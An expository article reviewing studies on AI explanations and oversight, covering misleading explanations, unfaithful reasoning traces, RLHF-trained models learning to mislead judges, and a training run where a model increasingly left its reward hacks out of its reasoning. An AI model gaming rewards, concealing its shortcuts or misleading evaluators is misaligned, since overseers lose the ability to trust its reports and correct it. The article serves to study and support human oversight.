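In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that did not fit the AI's advice. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged six buildings alone, 12 with one of four kinds of support, and then six more alone. The AI's advice was always correct. The researchers had GPT-4o write the wrong explanations, which described features of a different style, and they avoided features that people could rule out by looking at the photograph.

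| Support for the 12 buildings | Correct with support | Correct alone afterwards | Change since the first six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points |

While they had the AI's support, people who saw wrong explanations did worse than people who saw correct ones (p = 0.021), but not reliably worse than people who saw only the advice. The advice was always right, so each error meant rejecting a correct answer. When the explanation described a different style from the one advised, people still followed the advice 86% of the time, though they could open a description of all three styles whenever they liked. They were not asked to flag faulty explanations, so some may have noticed the mismatch and followed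 the advice anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues call the harm a "misinformation effect", after psychological studies in which misleading information distorted people's memory of an event. Their results do not establish the abstract's claim that it also impaired people's later work without the AI. The difference in final test scores between people who had seen wrong explanations and those who had seen correct ones could have been due to chance (p = 0.085), and people who had seen wrong explanations still improved over the session. Their scores fell by about 23 points once the AI was gone, but so did the scores of people who had seen only the advice.

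The evidence that wrong explanations damaged people's understanding is somewhat better. When participants described the three styles in their own words, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, and those who had seen only the advice scored 62.4% (p = 0.046). The wrong-explanation group did not score reliably lower than the other two groups. If the effect is real, it could matter for oversight, because a loan officer who reads unfaithful explanations of good decisions for months may form a false picture of how the system works.

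### Accurate statements about a wrong diagnosis

An explanation can also be accurate when the advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) studied both mismatches with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, deciding whether a finding named by an AI, such as pneumonia, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 of its suggestions without explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a sentence or two of text, and 20 with both.

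Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its content was clinically correct. These ratings measure whether the explanation is true of the patient, not whether it reflects how the AI reached its verdict. The AI reached its verdict first and then used it as an input when writing the explanation, so the text might describe the X-ray well and still support a finding that was not there.

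When the AI was wrong but its text explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation (p < 0.05). Across all the wrong suggestions, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and maps together. People who check each sentence against the X-ray and find it correct may take that as support for the diagnosis.

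Inaccurate explanations of wrong advice, by contrast, could help people notice the error, as self-contradictory explanations did in Kim and colleagues' study. People's accuracy therefore depended on whether the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. When both were good or both were bad, people who saw text and saliency maps together did better than those who saw no explanation, by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures). When they did not match, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. These gains and losses cancelled out, and overall no display was significantly better than another.

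Participants ranked the text explanations highest and the saliency maps lowest. They also judged the AI with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

Tools that explain complex models usually approximate them, so their explanations can be more or less faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much faithfulness people need. They invented a classifier whose rule they knew exactly. It sorted wavy lines into two classes by whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look.

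One group saw a heatmap that covered the right stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways to overlap that stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true reason | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly | Said they understood how the AI works |
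|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

At 70% overlap, people did little better than guessing, and reducing faithfulness further made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfectly faithful heatmaps, fewer than half of the people correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions. A displaced heatmap looked just like a correct one, and about two in five people who saw the least faithful heatmaps still said they understood the AI.

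Designers can't easily tell whether a tool is faithful enough. A common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. Baer and colleagues point out that the scores depend on how the tester removes the features, and that different measures can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

The experiment measured prediction, not the detection of errors, and had no group without heatmaps. Its AI was always right, so a faithful explanation was always a good guide to the task. When a decision is misaligned, however, a faithful explanation will show a reason that the overseer should reject. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately to find out whether people notice the errors.

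### Gaps, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one image with a short scenario, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 15.5% of the sound reasoning, and the last column uses this as the false-alarm rate in the formula for sensitivity.

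| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People were about half as sensitive to missing steps as to the other flaws. Readers can see a contradiction or an invention in the text, but they have to infer a missing step from what should be there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. When people missed a flaw of any kind, they agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Missing steps were also the most common of these flaws in reasoning that six models wrote for similar scenarios.

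Confident wording made people less likely to flag an error. They did so 40.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. These rates appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so confident wording may make people less likely to object to any reasoning, sound or not.

A second AI can help find missing steps in reasoning, but the request that found the most also raised the most false alarms. When asked generally to look for errors, a model found 31% of the missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. When given a description of each type of error, it found 79% with the same false alarm rate. When asked specifically to look for omissions, it found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

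### When a trace leaves out the cause

A careful reader could find a missing step in a reasoning trace, but the trace can leave out what caused the decision and still be a complete argument.

To measure this, researchers add an influence themselves and count how often the trace mentions it:

omission rate = P(trace does not mention the influence | the influence changed the answer)

In 2025, a team at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and such rates vary with the kind of hint, so these figures are not estimates for the models people use now.

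The trace may also show less of a model's reasoning in future, and overseers can't read reasoning that a model does not write down. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called "recurrent depth" to work outside the usual sequence of steps.

### How training can make explanations worse

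Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people judge to be good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that this can reward persuasion instead of accuracy. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text. Training made the models better at convincing these judges but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

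The judges had too little time to check everything, so training favoured answers whose faults they would miss, even though nobody had set out to make these models deceptive. The models were small and are now long out of date, but a bank that trained a system on its officers' approvals would create the same incentive.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could teach it to cheat without writing about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that the run accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks" (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

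| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in its solutions suggest, it took 126 by the end and mentioned about 80. An overseer who counted the mentions would see a fall of about 10%, and one who searched for words related to hacking would see a fall of 61%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

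In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the process that scored the model, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning. A model with that ability could presumably keep a shortcut out of its written reasoning more easily if training rewarded it.

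The same trace could therefore be good evidence from one model and poor evidence from another, depending on how the developers trained them. An overseer can't tell from the text whether a trace is good evidence.

### Checks that do not depend on the system's honesty

An overseer can test some explanations without relying on the system that produced them.

| Form | Independent check | What the check leaves open |
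|---|---|---|
| Quoted source | Find the passage and read it in context | Whether the source influenced the decision, and whether better sources disagree |
| Counterfactual | Change the file as described and run the system again | What other changes would do |
| Sufficient reason | Prove that no other facts can alter the decision | How the system reached the decision |
| Reasoning trace or written justification | Check its facts and logic | Whether it reports what drove the decision |

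A quotation protects against false statements about the case, but it does little to prevent unfaithful explanations, since a system can decide for one reason and then find a genuine quotation that supports a different one.

Counterfactuals are much easier to check than sufficient reasons. A counterfactual concerns one altered case, so running the AI once on that case can confirm or refute it. A sufficient reason covers every case that shares the listed facts. If a file contains 30 yes-or-no facts and the explanation names two, the other 28 can combine in about 268 million ways. One exception among these refutes the explanation, but confirming it takes a proof that no exception exists.

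When a proof is not feasible, random tests can put an upper bound on how often the explanation fails. If n randomly chosen cases that share the facts listed in the explanation all receive the same decision, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3/n of such cases are exceptions. For 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. It applies only to the population from which the tester drew the cases, and the exceptions could be the cases that matter.

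Running the system on altered copies of a file, the method used earlier to show that a postcode mattered, can also expose an unfaithful explanation. Two runs are enough to show that the low-income applicant was approved because of her postcode and not, as the explanation stated, her good record. The system would still approve her with a bad record, but not with an ordinary postcode. The officer could also submit a copy of the late payer's file in which every payment is on time. If the system refuses that copy, it has been counting his late payments in his favour, even if the explanation gives a different reason.

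These checks also have limits. Changing one fact at a time would reveal nothing about the original applicant, because no single change reverses her approval. The officer must also test the same version of the system that made the decision, and the system must treat test files the same way as real ones. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so one run is not enough. If a change flips the decision in only 10% of runs, an officer who makes 20 runs still has a 12% chance of seeing no flip.

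For the same reason, the officer can partly check a reasoning trace's claims about causes by varying any factor the trace mentions and seeing whether the decision changes. Factors the trace leaves out are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers could count omissions because they had planted the hints themselves, but the officer has to guess what to vary and has only the trace to reveal an influence nobody has thought of.
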